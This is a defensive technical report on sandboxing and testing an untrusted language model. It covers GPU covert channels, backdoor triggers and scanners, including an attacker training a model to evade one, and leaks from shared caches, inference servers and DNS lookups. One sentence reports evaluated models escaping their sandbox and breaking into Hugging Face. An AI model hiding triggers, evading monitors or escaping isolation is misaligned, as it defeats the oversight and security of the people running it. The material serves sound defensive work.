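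The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each area of the host's memory. When the count for an area reaches a threshold, normally 256, the driver moves that area's data to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. All the GPU's partitions share a limited supply of counters, so a program that uses many areas of memory can take counters from a program in another partition. The second program's data then does not move when it should, and the second program can detect this from the speed of its own memory accesses.

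This makes a covert channel much like the ones on Lampson's list. A program sends a one by taking over the counters and a zero by doing nothing. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits a second between two partitions, with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two groups of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits a second and the error rate to about 5%. A second method, which measures delays in the shared driver, reached 8,100 bits a second but succeeded in only about half of the attempts.

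Whether 8,500 bits a second is dangerous depends on the size of what an attacker wants to steal. A 4-kilobyte file of passwords or keys contains 32,768 bits, and the company's 35-gigabyte model contains 280 billion:

32,768 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 3.9 seconds

280,000,000,000 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 381 days

At a 1.5% error rate, roughly 490 of the small file's bits would arrive wrong. The sender could add extra bits to correct them. If the errors are random flips, this would make the transfer at least an eighth longer, but the file would still arrive in under five seconds. The model would take about seven months to send, even at 15,500 bits a second. The leak is a serious threat to keys and passwords but a very slow way to steal a large model.

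The covert channel requires hostile code at both ends. A compromised model could send the data, and the attacker could rent another partition of the same GPU to receive it. A company that uses every partition itself faces less risk, unless it runs a second compromised program.

A spy can also learn about a victim's activity without the victim's help. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified which of 20 language models was running in another partition with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their detector on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, still well above the 5% expected from guessing. For one small model that handled one request at a time, they also estimated the combined length of a question and answer to within about five tokens (words or parts of words) on average, but they did not recover the text.

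NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack does not require customers to share NVLink, and that customers could still affect one another through the driver in systems with several GH200s.

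NVIDIA's description fits the spying results, which reveal which program is running and roughly how much it is doing. It fits the covert channel less well, because a cooperating sender chooses exactly which bits to transmit. At 8,500 bits a second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 0.03 seconds. A cooperating sender is a realistic danger for anyone running a model that may be compromised.

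Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest closing the leak by giving each partition its own counters and separating the driver's work for different partitions. NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software gives each user a separate driver inside a VM, but NVIDIA does not offer it for machines with Arm processors, such as the GH200. Even if it did, the host software that manages the virtual GPUs might leak similar timing information.

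### Sharing a GPU or giving it to one VM

An owner can let several containers take turns on a GPU, give each container a MIG partition, or pass the whole GPU to one VM. In the first two cases, the containers share a driver in the host's kernel. In the third, the driver runs in the VM's own kernel, and the IOMMU restricts the GPU to the VM's memory.

| Failure | Containers sharing a GPU | Container with a MIG partition | Whole GPU passed to one VM |
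|---|---|---|---|
| Path error in the Container Toolkit | Can expose the host | Can expose the host | Can expose the VM, if it runs containers |
| Flaw in the GPU driver | Can expose the host | Can expose the host | Can expose the VM |
| Flipped bits in GPU memory | Can expose other users and the host | Unknown; researchers have not shown flips on the HBM that most such GPUs use | Can expose the VM or stop the GPU |
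| Timing leak through the GPU | Possible | Demonstrated on the GH200 | No other user to receive it |

Passing the whole GPU to a VM does not remove the flaws, but it limits what an attacker gains from them. Hostile code using GPUBreach's methods could gain administrator rights in a VM that the company already planned to delete, but it would still have to get past the hypervisor or the IOMMU to reach the host. MIG helps prevent one user from taking another's memory or computing time, but containers that use it still share the host's kernel.

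VMs can also share a GPU through vGPU software, but then the host needs additional privileged code to divide the GPU. Security NEXT reports that the September 2026 bulletin listed 114 flaws, counting those in the vGPU software, and that at least one of the vGPU flaws was critical. Sharing a GPU among VMs is better than sharing it among containers because each VM has its own kernel, but the trusted computing base is larger than when the GPU has only one user.

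Giving each VM a whole GPU is expensive because a provider can't rent out the idle time, so it has a reason to prefer sharing. The small company has one model to test and no other customers on the machine, so it gains little from dividing a GPU.

If the company later has to test with a GPU, the engineer should add it to the VM on the spare desktop and keep the machine off the network. Before the test, the engineer should confirm that the IOMMU is on, turn on ECC if the GPU supports it, and install the newest driver. If the VM also runs containers, it needs Container Toolkit 1.19.1 or later. Programs have sometimes been able to read data that an earlier program left in GPU memory, so the engineer should shut the machine down completely before anyone else uses the GPU.

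## What can a test without a GPU or real data show?

Leaving out the GPU keeps all of these flaws out of the sandbox, but it makes the model much slower. That limits how many questions the engineer can ask, so the company needs to know how long a useful test will take.

### How long the test takes

Because a language model reads nearly all its weights for each token it writes, memory bandwidth limits its speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the limit for one request at a time:

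tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Suppose the company wants 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, or five million tokens. A server processor that reads 300 gigabytes a second could generate at most 300 ÷ 35, or about 8.6, tokens a second, so it would need about a week. An H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, could generate about 96 tokens a second and finish in about 15 hours.

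Published benchmarks suggest that 300 gigabytes a second is realistic for a good server but that software often wastes much of it. *Llama-Mobile* (2026) measured 258 gigabytes a second on Amazon's Graviton4 processor with an 11-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. With the weights compressed to under 3 bits, the rate fell to 120, probably because unpacking them takes extra work. In *Weight Placement Is Not Enough* (2026), an existing CPU program reached only 24–46% of the available bandwidth, and one the researchers had tuned reached 63–78%. Across that range, the company's test would take between nine days and four weeks. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter model on a two-processor server took more than 200 milliseconds per token, or under five tokens a second.

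The GPU figure is optimistic too. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth when it ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one request at a time. At that rate, the company's five million tokens would take a little over two days. A larger model would probably reach a higher percentage, because the study attributes the shortfall to a delay in starting each calculation, and that delay matters less when the calculations are longer.

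However, the company's spare machine is a desktop, not a server. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits ran at 2.36 tokens a second on a 2022 consumer desktop processor and 0.62 on a 2018 consumer laptop processor. The table scales the desktop result to 70 billion parameters.

| Machine, one request at a time | Tokens per second | Time for five million tokens |
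|---|---|---|
| H100, upper limit | 96 | 15 hours |
| Server CPU at 300 GB/s, upper limit | 8.6 | 7 days |
| Server CPU at 24–78% of that limit | 2.1–6.7 | 9–28 days |
| Desktop CPU, estimated | 0.9 | 9 weeks |

Answering several requests at once, called batching, can shorten these times a lot because each reading of the weights serves all of them. Adding requests raises the total speed until the processor can't do the arithmetic any faster. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, that happened at about 64 requests with 8-bit weights and about 512 with 16-bit weights. They used a server processor with special circuits for multiplying matrices, and a desktop would reach its limit with far fewer requests. Memory also limits batching, because each conversation needs its own working memory and the company's container has only 13 gigabytes to spare.

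AMD (2026) ran 128 requests at once on one of its 128-core server processors. A 31-billion-parameter model at 8 bits handled 156 tokens a second with the standard version of llama.cpp and 286 with AMD's add-on. Only a fifth of these were output tokens, since each request had a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. Scaled to 70 billion parameters, the output rate is roughly 14 to 25 tokens a second, so a large server could finish the company's test in two to four days without a GPU.

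A mixture-of-experts model can run faster because it divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If the company's model used 10 billion of its 70 billion parameters per token, it would read about 5 gigabytes per token, and reading 300 gigabytes a second would raise its limit to 60 tokens a second. The model would still need 35 gigabytes of memory, because the next token might use any expert. Batching also helps less, since different requests use different experts. Even so, with AMD's add-on, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B ran twice as fast as the 31-billion-parameter model, although Mixtral is larger.

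With only the desktop, the engineer can request less output. The model would take about 30 hours to generate a thousand answers of 100 tokens each and perhaps another 13 to process the prompts, which fits into a weekend. A script on the host can divide the work into two-hour sessions and restore the clean snapshot between them.

### What the engineer can see

Some of the most useful evidence appears before the model answers anything. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, 22 acted while a program was loading them and the other 19 only when the program used them, so the engineer has to record what happens at both stages.

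A raw record of requests to the kernel is hard to interpret because loading one model can produce thousands of them, nearly all harmless. Ali and Case describe an earlier method that looked for suspicious requests one at a time, and 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, instead listed what a model-running program normally does at each stage and treated anything else as suspicious. They loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which were malicious. That is about one in 3,400, close to the rate in Ali and Case's survey.

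Neither project checked single files as large as the company's 35-gigabyte model, but the engineer can copy the idea. The engineer first loads a trusted model of the same type and records which files the inference server opens and which programs it starts, then compares the suspect model's run with that record. To run a model, llama.cpp mainly needs to read its own libraries and the model file, reserve memory, start threads and print text. If it tries to open a network connection or start another program, the company should reject the model, even though the sandbox blocked the attempt. The engineer should keep the record outside the container, where it is harder for hostile code to alter.

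Seeing no harmful behavior in a test is weaker evidence than seeing some. On the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, Ali and Case's tool raised no false alarms but missed 37. Of those, one contained no attack, 23 ran harmlessly, for example by just printing a message, and four were broken. The other nine are more worrying because their code would have worked on a different machine. Four needed Windows, and five needed software packages that the researchers had not installed. Once they installed the packages, they detected all five.

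The engineer should therefore confirm that the model loaded fully and answered questions before counting the test as clean. The engineer should also find the cause of any crash, which may be only a damaged download but could be a file exploiting a memory error in the parser. In a separate check, Ali and Case's tool missed three malicious models, two of which had crashed the loading software before their code could run.

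A model's answers can reveal that it is poor or openly hostile. They can also expose some deliberate tampering, because some poisoned models misbehave without a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) studies models that an attacker has trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. A few dozen coding questions might expose such a model if someone checks the code for security flaws as well as whether it works.

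### Invented customers and fake keys

Synthetic data is invented records that resemble real ones. Its main purpose here is to make a leak harmless. It also lets a simple program inside the sandbox check whether the model gave the right delivery date or account balance, because the engineer knows the correct answers. The engineer can also include cases that are rare in real records, such as a customer with two accounts under the same name.

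Each invented customer should have one unique detail, such as an unusual street name. If that detail appears in a conversation about someone else, the software is mixing up its users or keeping data it should have deleted. But invented questions tend to be tidier than real ones. Real customers make spelling mistakes, switch languages and paste in long email threads, so a model that does well on invented questions may do badly with real customers.

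Fake credentials, often called honeytokens, have no legitimate use, so any use of them is a clear sign of an intruder, as *PHANTOM* (2026) explains. In a sandbox with no network, hostile code can't try a stolen key anywhere, so the engineer has to look for attempts to read it. Ali and Case's tool missed one malicious model because it doesn't raise an alarm when a program only reads a sensitive file, which ordinary software sometimes does. If the fake key is in a folder that the inference server never uses, even reading it is suspicious.

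The fake key should look like one the company might have, since *PHANTOM* warns that skilled attackers recognise generic decoys. It must not open any real account. If the company registers the key with a service that reports attempts to use it, an alert even weeks later would reveal a leak from the sandbox that the engineer had missed.

### What no failures in a thousand answers means

Suppose the engineer asks 1,000 questions and finds no bad answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on a fraction p of such questions, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is:

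(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and says that it works for n above 30. After 1,000 clean answers, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. After 10,000, the limit is 0.03%.

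These limits are less reassuring for a busy service. At a rate of 0.03%, a service that answers 1,000 questions a day would still give about 110 bad answers a year.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer recognises every failure. If they notice only half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. At 30 seconds an answer, one person would need about 83 hours to read 10,000 answers carefully, or about eight hours to read 1,000. For a small company, a faster computer may therefore do little to shorten the test unless a program can check most of the answers.

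Most importantly, the test questions must resemble the ones the model will get later. The 3/n rule applies to questions drawn at random from the same mix, so it does not cover questions to which an attacker has added a trigger.

### Triggers the test may never meet

Random questions have almost no chance of containing a well-chosen trigger. One of the models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token sequences. Trying all of them at one per second would take about 77 years, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

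A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that behave well during testing and turn harmful when their instructions mention a particular year. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can also spread a trigger over several messages, or make further training activate the backdoor. The engineer can try some obvious conditions, such as future dates, the company's name and the exact instructions the model will have in production, but these tests cover only the conditions the engineer thinks of.

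Hardware can also trigger a backdoor, so a test without a GPU could miss one. Different chips round numbers slightly differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), researchers used this to alter models so that a chosen input gave different results on different hardware, succeeding more than 90% of the time. The threat is narrow because the attack doesn't work on arbitrary inputs. The company can reduce the risk by repeating part of the test on the type of GPU it will use in production. It should also test the version it will deploy, because the 35-gigabyte copy may behave differently from the 140-gigabyte original.

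Ali and Case warn that some hostile code, too, may run only after a delay or on a certain kind of machine. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model file in circulation that tried to avoid this sort of monitoring, but they do not claim that their own tool would withstand such an attempt.

### Searching for the trigger

The company could search for a trigger rather than rely on finding one by chance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three tendencies of backdoored models. They tend to repeat fragments of their backdoor training examples, sometimes including the trigger. When the trigger is present, their attention is concentrated on it and largely excludes the rest of the prompt, and their answers become unusually predictable. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by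 how strongly they produce these effects. It doesn't have to find the exact wording of a trigger, because many backdoored models also respond to part of one.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). By contrast, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* marked every clean model as suspicious. If the first scanner's rates held for the company's model, a clean scan would cut the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about eight. But with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

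Each of the 41 backdoors also produced a fixed response. Microsoft says its scanner has more difficulty with varied outputs, such as insecure code. The largest model it tested had 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the company's model. The scanner only needs to run the model, not train it, so it could in principle work without a GPU, but it would be slow.

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was adapted from, without running the suspect model. It calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers affect each token in the vocabulary, and whether that effect is unusual compared with several harmless adaptations of the same original. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. In a related test, a version of the method flagged none of six clean models.

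Khilar then tried to defeat the method. When the attacker's training included a penalty for leaving this kind of trace, the method failed to identify a trigger token in any of eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The main experiments used models with only about 360 million parameters, and Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that did far worse at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

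| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models | Fixed responses; models up to 14 billion parameters |
| Khilar's method, ordinary attacker | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a related test | Very small models; needs the original model |
| Khilar's method, attacker who trains against it | 0 of 8 | Not applicable | The backdoor still works fully |

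Other methods give the engineer only clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them triggered the backdoor. An engineer who tried those phrases and saw normal answers could easily have dismissed a correct warning.

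Monitoring a model's answers may also catch a backdoor as it activates. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with its normal ones and reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but it tested only one backdoored model. Monitoring can't help before launch unless the trigger happens to appear.

Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that, for some types of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. The proofs do not cover an attacker who has to teach the model its backdoor through training examples, which may leave traces. After a multi-year US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that large language models are an unsolved security problem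 and that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. If a scan finds a trigger, the company should therefore discard the model instead of trying to repair it.

### What a clean result allows

If a weekend of tests on the desktop finds no problems, the company can say that these exact files, loaded by this version of the software, did nothing unexpected while the engineer was watching. On questions like those in the test, at most 0.3% of answers are likely to be visibly bad. If a scan for triggers also finds nothing, the simplest kind of backdoor is less likely.

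That is enough to justify the next trial, on production hardware but still with invented customers. If that trial also goes well, the company can let a few employees use the model for low-risk work, provided they read every answer before anyone acts on it. Passing these tests does not justify giving the model passwords, open network access or permission to act alone, because a model with a well-hidden trigger would also have passed. The company should give the model only the permissions it would accept for a model with a backdoor.

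## Where does isolation break down in a working service?

Suppose the model passes its tests and a cautious trial with employees, and the company puts it on its website to answer customers' questions about their orders. For this job, the model needs almost everything it lacked in the sandbox, where it had no GPU, network connection or real data and kept nothing between sessions.

| What the company needs | Channel it reopens | Possible harm |
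|---|---|---|
| Answers in seconds | The GPU and its driver | Mining; escape through a driver or hardware flaw |
| Answers that fit the customer | Real questions, order records and documents | Theft of customer data |
| A service that customers can reach | Incoming connections | Attacks on the inference server; free use of the model by strangers; messages that contain a backdoor's trigger |
| Order look-ups, emails and file storage | Credentials and connections to other systems | Stolen keys; harmful actions in the company's name |
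| Less repeated calculation | A cache that customers share | One customer learns what another asked |
| Records for repairs and billing | Logs | Keys and conversations that outlast the session |
| Cheaper hardware | Machines shared with strangers | An attack on someone else's service reaches the company's data |
| Software updates and name lookups | Package mirrors and name servers | A route out of the sandbox |

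Incoming connections probably change the danger most. Only the engineer could talk to the model in the sandbox, but someone who planted a backdoor can send the trigger through the website and read the reply. The company must also protect the server from its users and the users from one another, which wasn't necessary when one engineer was the only user.

Strangers constantly search for such servers. A decoy that the security company Symantec set up to resemble an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. One attacker sent the decoy full instructions for an agent that would use someone else's model, at the owner's expense, to plan break-ins and install cryptocurrency miners.

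### The path of one question

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, divide AI services into five layers, from the supply of models to the use of their answers. When a customer of the small company asks where a parcel is, the question takes roughly this path:

1. The gateway checks who the customer is, limits how many requests they can send and records their usage. Every customer's requests pass through it, and many gateways also log them.
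2. The company's application builds the prompt. It joins the company's standing instructions, the question and the customer's order record into one text. If it fetches the wrong record, one customer's data goes straight into another's answer.
3. The scheduler, usually part of the inference server, decides which requests to process together. Requests from different customers join the same batch here.
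4. The inference server passes the batch to the GPU. Several customers' prompts are now in the server's memory and the GPU's memory at the same time.
5. The server keeps some intermediate results in a cache. If another customer's prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them.
6. The answer returns through the gateway, usually a token at a time.

In steps 3 to 5, only software keeps the customers apart. A backdoored model works only from one customer's prompt when it generates that customer's answer, but hostile code in the inference server can read every prompt the server is handling. Custom code in the model's package, or an attacker who breaks into the server, is therefore a greater risk to the company than the weights alone.

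A server can mix up different customers' images. vLLM lets an application give each image an identifier so that the server doesn't have to process the same image twice. vLLM's *Security* warns that if two customers use the same identifier for different images, the server uses whichever arrived first for both. If the company's application gave every upload the identifier "photo1", a customer who sent a picture of a broken lamp could get an answer about someone else's passport.

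The last step can leak even when the connection is encrypted. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of commercial assistants that sent each token in its own encrypted packet. The researchers inferred the tokens' lengths from the packets' sizes, then used those lengths to reconstruct 29% of the answers and identify the topic of 55%. This attack requires access to the network traffic but not to the server.

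### What a shared cache gives away

The cache in step 5 stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model calculates for each token and needs again for every later token. They depend only on the text up to that point, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same keys and values for that opening.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how inference servers find results they can reuse. The server divides a prompt into blocks of B tokens and labels each block with a hash function H:

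h₀ = H(first B tokens)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens)

Each label depends on the one before it, so a matching label means that two prompts are identical up to the end of that block. The label does not depend on who sent the prompt. For example, the server can process 1,500 tokens of the company's standing instructions once and reuse the result for every customer.

Reusing cached text also leaks information, because the server starts its answer sooner when the opening of a prompt is already in the cache. A customer can guess how another customer's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply. Research cited by vLLM found that response times distinguished cached from uncached text almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1, when the matching text was only eight tokens long.

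The guess must match everything from the first token onwards, so the order of the prompt matters. If the application puts the customer's question directly after the standing instructions, an attacker's prompt already starts the same way and the attacker has to guess only the question. If the customer's order record comes before the question, the attacker's prompt has a different record there and can't match.

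Customers can sometimes detect a shared cache without timing responses, because AI providers often report how many tokens they read from the cache. Many companies buy answers from a large provider through a relay, a gateway that serves many customers. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used the cached-token reports to test whether relays isolate their customers from one another. They opened two accounts, Alice and Bob. Alice sent a long random prompt, Bob sent the same prompt, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent an unrelated one. If the provider reported cached tokens for the second and third requests but not for the first and fourth, Bob had read something from the cache that only Alice could have put there.

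All five open-source gateways in the study failed this test when customers shared one provider credential, and none gave each customer a separate credential by default. Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. Their tests covered 80.5% of its eligible traffic and found the leak on 12 of 28 model listings. Those 12 listings carried 33.7% of the traffic.

Careful settings can't always prevent this. Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each workspace but limits an organisation to 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to let some of them share a cache unless it adds its own separation.

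An attacker usually learns little. A positive result shows that somebody on the same relay recently sent a particular text, such as a leaked contract template, but not who sent it. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight successive pieces of a hidden text that they had planted, but those pieces carried only 16 bits in total, or 65,536 possibilities. Recovering a long private document this way would be much harder, because the attacker would need precise reports, a stable route and enough money for all the guesses.

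An operator of vLLM can separate customers' cached text by adding a secret value to each request, but the software does not do this by default. This protection has also failed in some conversations with tools, where a flaw listed by Corgea, a security company, made vLLM drop the secret value.

### Flaws that any customer can reach

An inference server processes whatever its customers send, so a mistake in the server can be as dangerous as one in the software that reads model files. The most serious mistakes let a customer's request run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes two flaws in vLLM's image handling, an information leak and a memory error, that together could give an attacker control of the server. Version 0.14.1 fixed them. A company that accepts only text avoids this class of flaw, so it shouldn't offer image uploads merely because the model supports them.

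Deserializing data from requests is also dangerous. vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 rebuilt program objects from data that users supplied. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, anyone with access to this feature could crash the server and possibly run code on it. A company would have been vulnerable even if its model files were safe.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws that its researchers found in Triton, another widely used inference server. The chain began with a minor information leak and could give an outsider full control without a login. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, attackers could steal models, expose data, alter answers and gain a foothold in the network. Altered answers would invalidate the company's testing, because customers would no longer get the tested model's answers. NVIDIA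 fixed the flaws in version 25.07, and nobody had seen an attack that used them by August 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025).

An attacker can do serious damage without running any code. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, had a flaw that let outsiders read the server's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), the leaked memory could include keys, system prompts and other users' conversations, and the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could try the attack.

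A login doesn't help if the software fails to enforce it. *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw that let people use vLLM without the key its owner had set. The flaw affected every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. Reviewers found it while auditing the source code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026).

The key also protects only some of the server's functions, as vLLM's developers warn. Without it, someone who can reach the server directly may still be able to run the model, pause it or, in some set-ups, replace its weights. The engineer's recorded checksums wouldn't reveal the replacement, because the files on disk would be unchanged. Only the gateway should therefore be able to contact the inference server.

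That makes the gateway a valuable target. A gateway often stores the keys for every AI provider a company uses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*). LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, had a flaw that let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine. In June 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting this flaw (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, 2026). Researchers found that a second flaw, in a library LiteLLM uses, could remove the need for a key. In October, the security company Check Point described two more LiteLLM flaws that could give ordinary users an administrator's powers.

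Corgea's list has 100 entries for vLLM. Some appear twice, and many describe ways to crash the server rather than take it over. A long list partly reflects close scrutiny, so it doesn't show that vLLM is less secure than a server nobody has examined. But the list includes a leak of data between users and a flaw that exposed leftover GPU memory in shared services. The company should expect more flaws of this kind in whichever server it chooses.

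### Clusters that trust their own network

If the company later wants the 140-gigabyte version of its model, it will need at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A busy service may need several machines. The inference server then has to divide the work and move cached results between them, using software that is usually designed for networks without attackers.

vLLM's developers say so openly. They describe all communication between machines as insecure by default and tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network. The PyTorch software underneath sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checking them. Its designers left out authorisation to make it faster.

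An operator can follow that advice and still leave the service exposed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM service that could let an attacker run code. Operators could give it a private network address, but PyTorch ignored that setting and listened on all of the machine's network interfaces. vLLM can use this part of PyTorch even on a single machine, so the small company needs a firewall even without a cluster.

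The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how Oligo found the same mistake in several inference servers, which accepted pickle data over the network without a login. It appeared first in Meta's software for its Llama models, and Oligo later found it in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and products from Microsoft and Modular. In at least a few cases, developers had copied the code directly from another project. Switching to a different server may therefore give less protection than expected.

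NVIDIA and Modular fixed their versions, but SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research server was still unfixed when Oligo published its findings. vLLM's developers decided not to fix their old engine, which newer versions no longer use by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* says they decided this because the fix would have been invasive and they expected few people to run the affected set-up. They advised anyone who did to use a secure network.

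vLLM can also spread its work with Ray, the program that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers exploited, and it then treats the whole group of machines as equally trustworthy. It can even copy nearly every environment variable from the main process to the other machines. If the company keeps a cloud storage key on the main machine, the key may end up on every GPU machine as well, where hostile code in the model's package could read it.

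### Neighbours on a hosting platform

Many companies rent a hosted model instead of running their own, so they share machines with other customers. In 2024, researchers at Wiz uploaded malicious models to two hosting platforms, Hugging Face and Replicate, and found ways to reach other customers' data. Both companies fixed the flaws before Wiz published its findings. Replicate also began encrypting its internal traffic and restricted network access for the containers that run customers' models.

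In a more recent case, a real attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang in November 2026 to run code on a server at NEAR AI, which hosts models for other companies. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker then downloaded account details for about 100 users through a system behind a chat feature that the company had retired. The attacker also gained access to 18 agents on an old system, including their chat histories, and to logs that contained two customers' keys.

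For part of that time, the attacker could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them. These included requests protected by confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a workload's memory hidden from the machine's operator. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes NEAR AI's explanation that the hardware does not protect against a flaw in the software running inside it. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored private chats or uploaded files.

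Most of the confirmed losses came from things the service no longer needed or had kept for convenience: a retired feature, an old system and keys in logs. Even as a customer, the small company can reduce some of this risk by keeping keys out of prompts and deleting accounts and agents it no longer uses.

Prompts also leak from hosting companies that have announced no breach. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers after the tests. The sample is too small to show how common such leaks are. The use of a planted secret proves that somebody saw the prompt, but not whether that person was an outside attacker or a dishonest employee.

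Renting also makes it harder to know which model is answering. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine providers that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A provider may have compressed the weights to save money, which is not an attack, but tests by the company renting the model apply only to the exact files it tested.

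Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of AI services and found only four that measured or demonstrated leaks between tenants through timing and similar signals. Three of them found leaks in working commercial services, but four studies are too few to estimate how many providers have the problem.

### Permitted services are part of the boundary

An operator who can't block all network traffic usually permits a few necessary services and blocks the rest. Each permitted service becomes part of the boundary, because hostile code can attack it or use it to pass messages.

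Amazon sells a sandbox in which AI agents can run code. One setting was supposed to block all network access but still allowed name lookups, as The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that code in the sandbox could use these lookups to receive commands and send data out. Amazon said the service was working as intended and told customers who need complete isolation to use a different setting. How much an attacker could steal depended on the cloud identity the customer had given the sandbox. The leak was slow, but it would have been serious if that identity had access to every stored file.

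Package mirrors, which supply copies of software from the internet, carry a similar risk. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their sandbox through its package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A mirror has to contact the internet to fetch new packages, so a single flaw in it could give a model in the sandbox internet access. If the company's service needs a fixed set of packages, the engineer can install them before the model starts and leave the mirror out.

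Some features rely on permitted network connections that are easy to overlook. For example, vLLM can download an image from a link that a customer sends. Unless the operator limits which sites vLLM can download from, a customer can send a link to an address inside the company's network, and the server will try to open it. That address could belong to the cloud metadata service, which can issue temporary keys. vLLM's demonstration tool for running model-written code has a similar weakness, because the container it uses can reach the network by default.

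A connection between a sandbox and its own host can be just as risky. NVIDIA's NemoClaw framework linked a sandbox to the host's network in a way that exposed a model running on the same computer. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that a malicious web page could have taken over the model's Ollama server and added lasting hidden instructions to the model without the user noticing. Even a model that had passed every test could have been compromised this way. NSFOCUS knew of no real attacks when researchers disclosed the flaw in August 2026.

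For every service the sandbox may contact, the engineer should check what else that service can contact. A name server may forward queries to servers anywhere on the internet. A logging system may have write access to the company's main database. An order database on the approved list may hold every customer's records, even though the chatbot needs only the record of the person asking.

### Services that can stay nearly isolated

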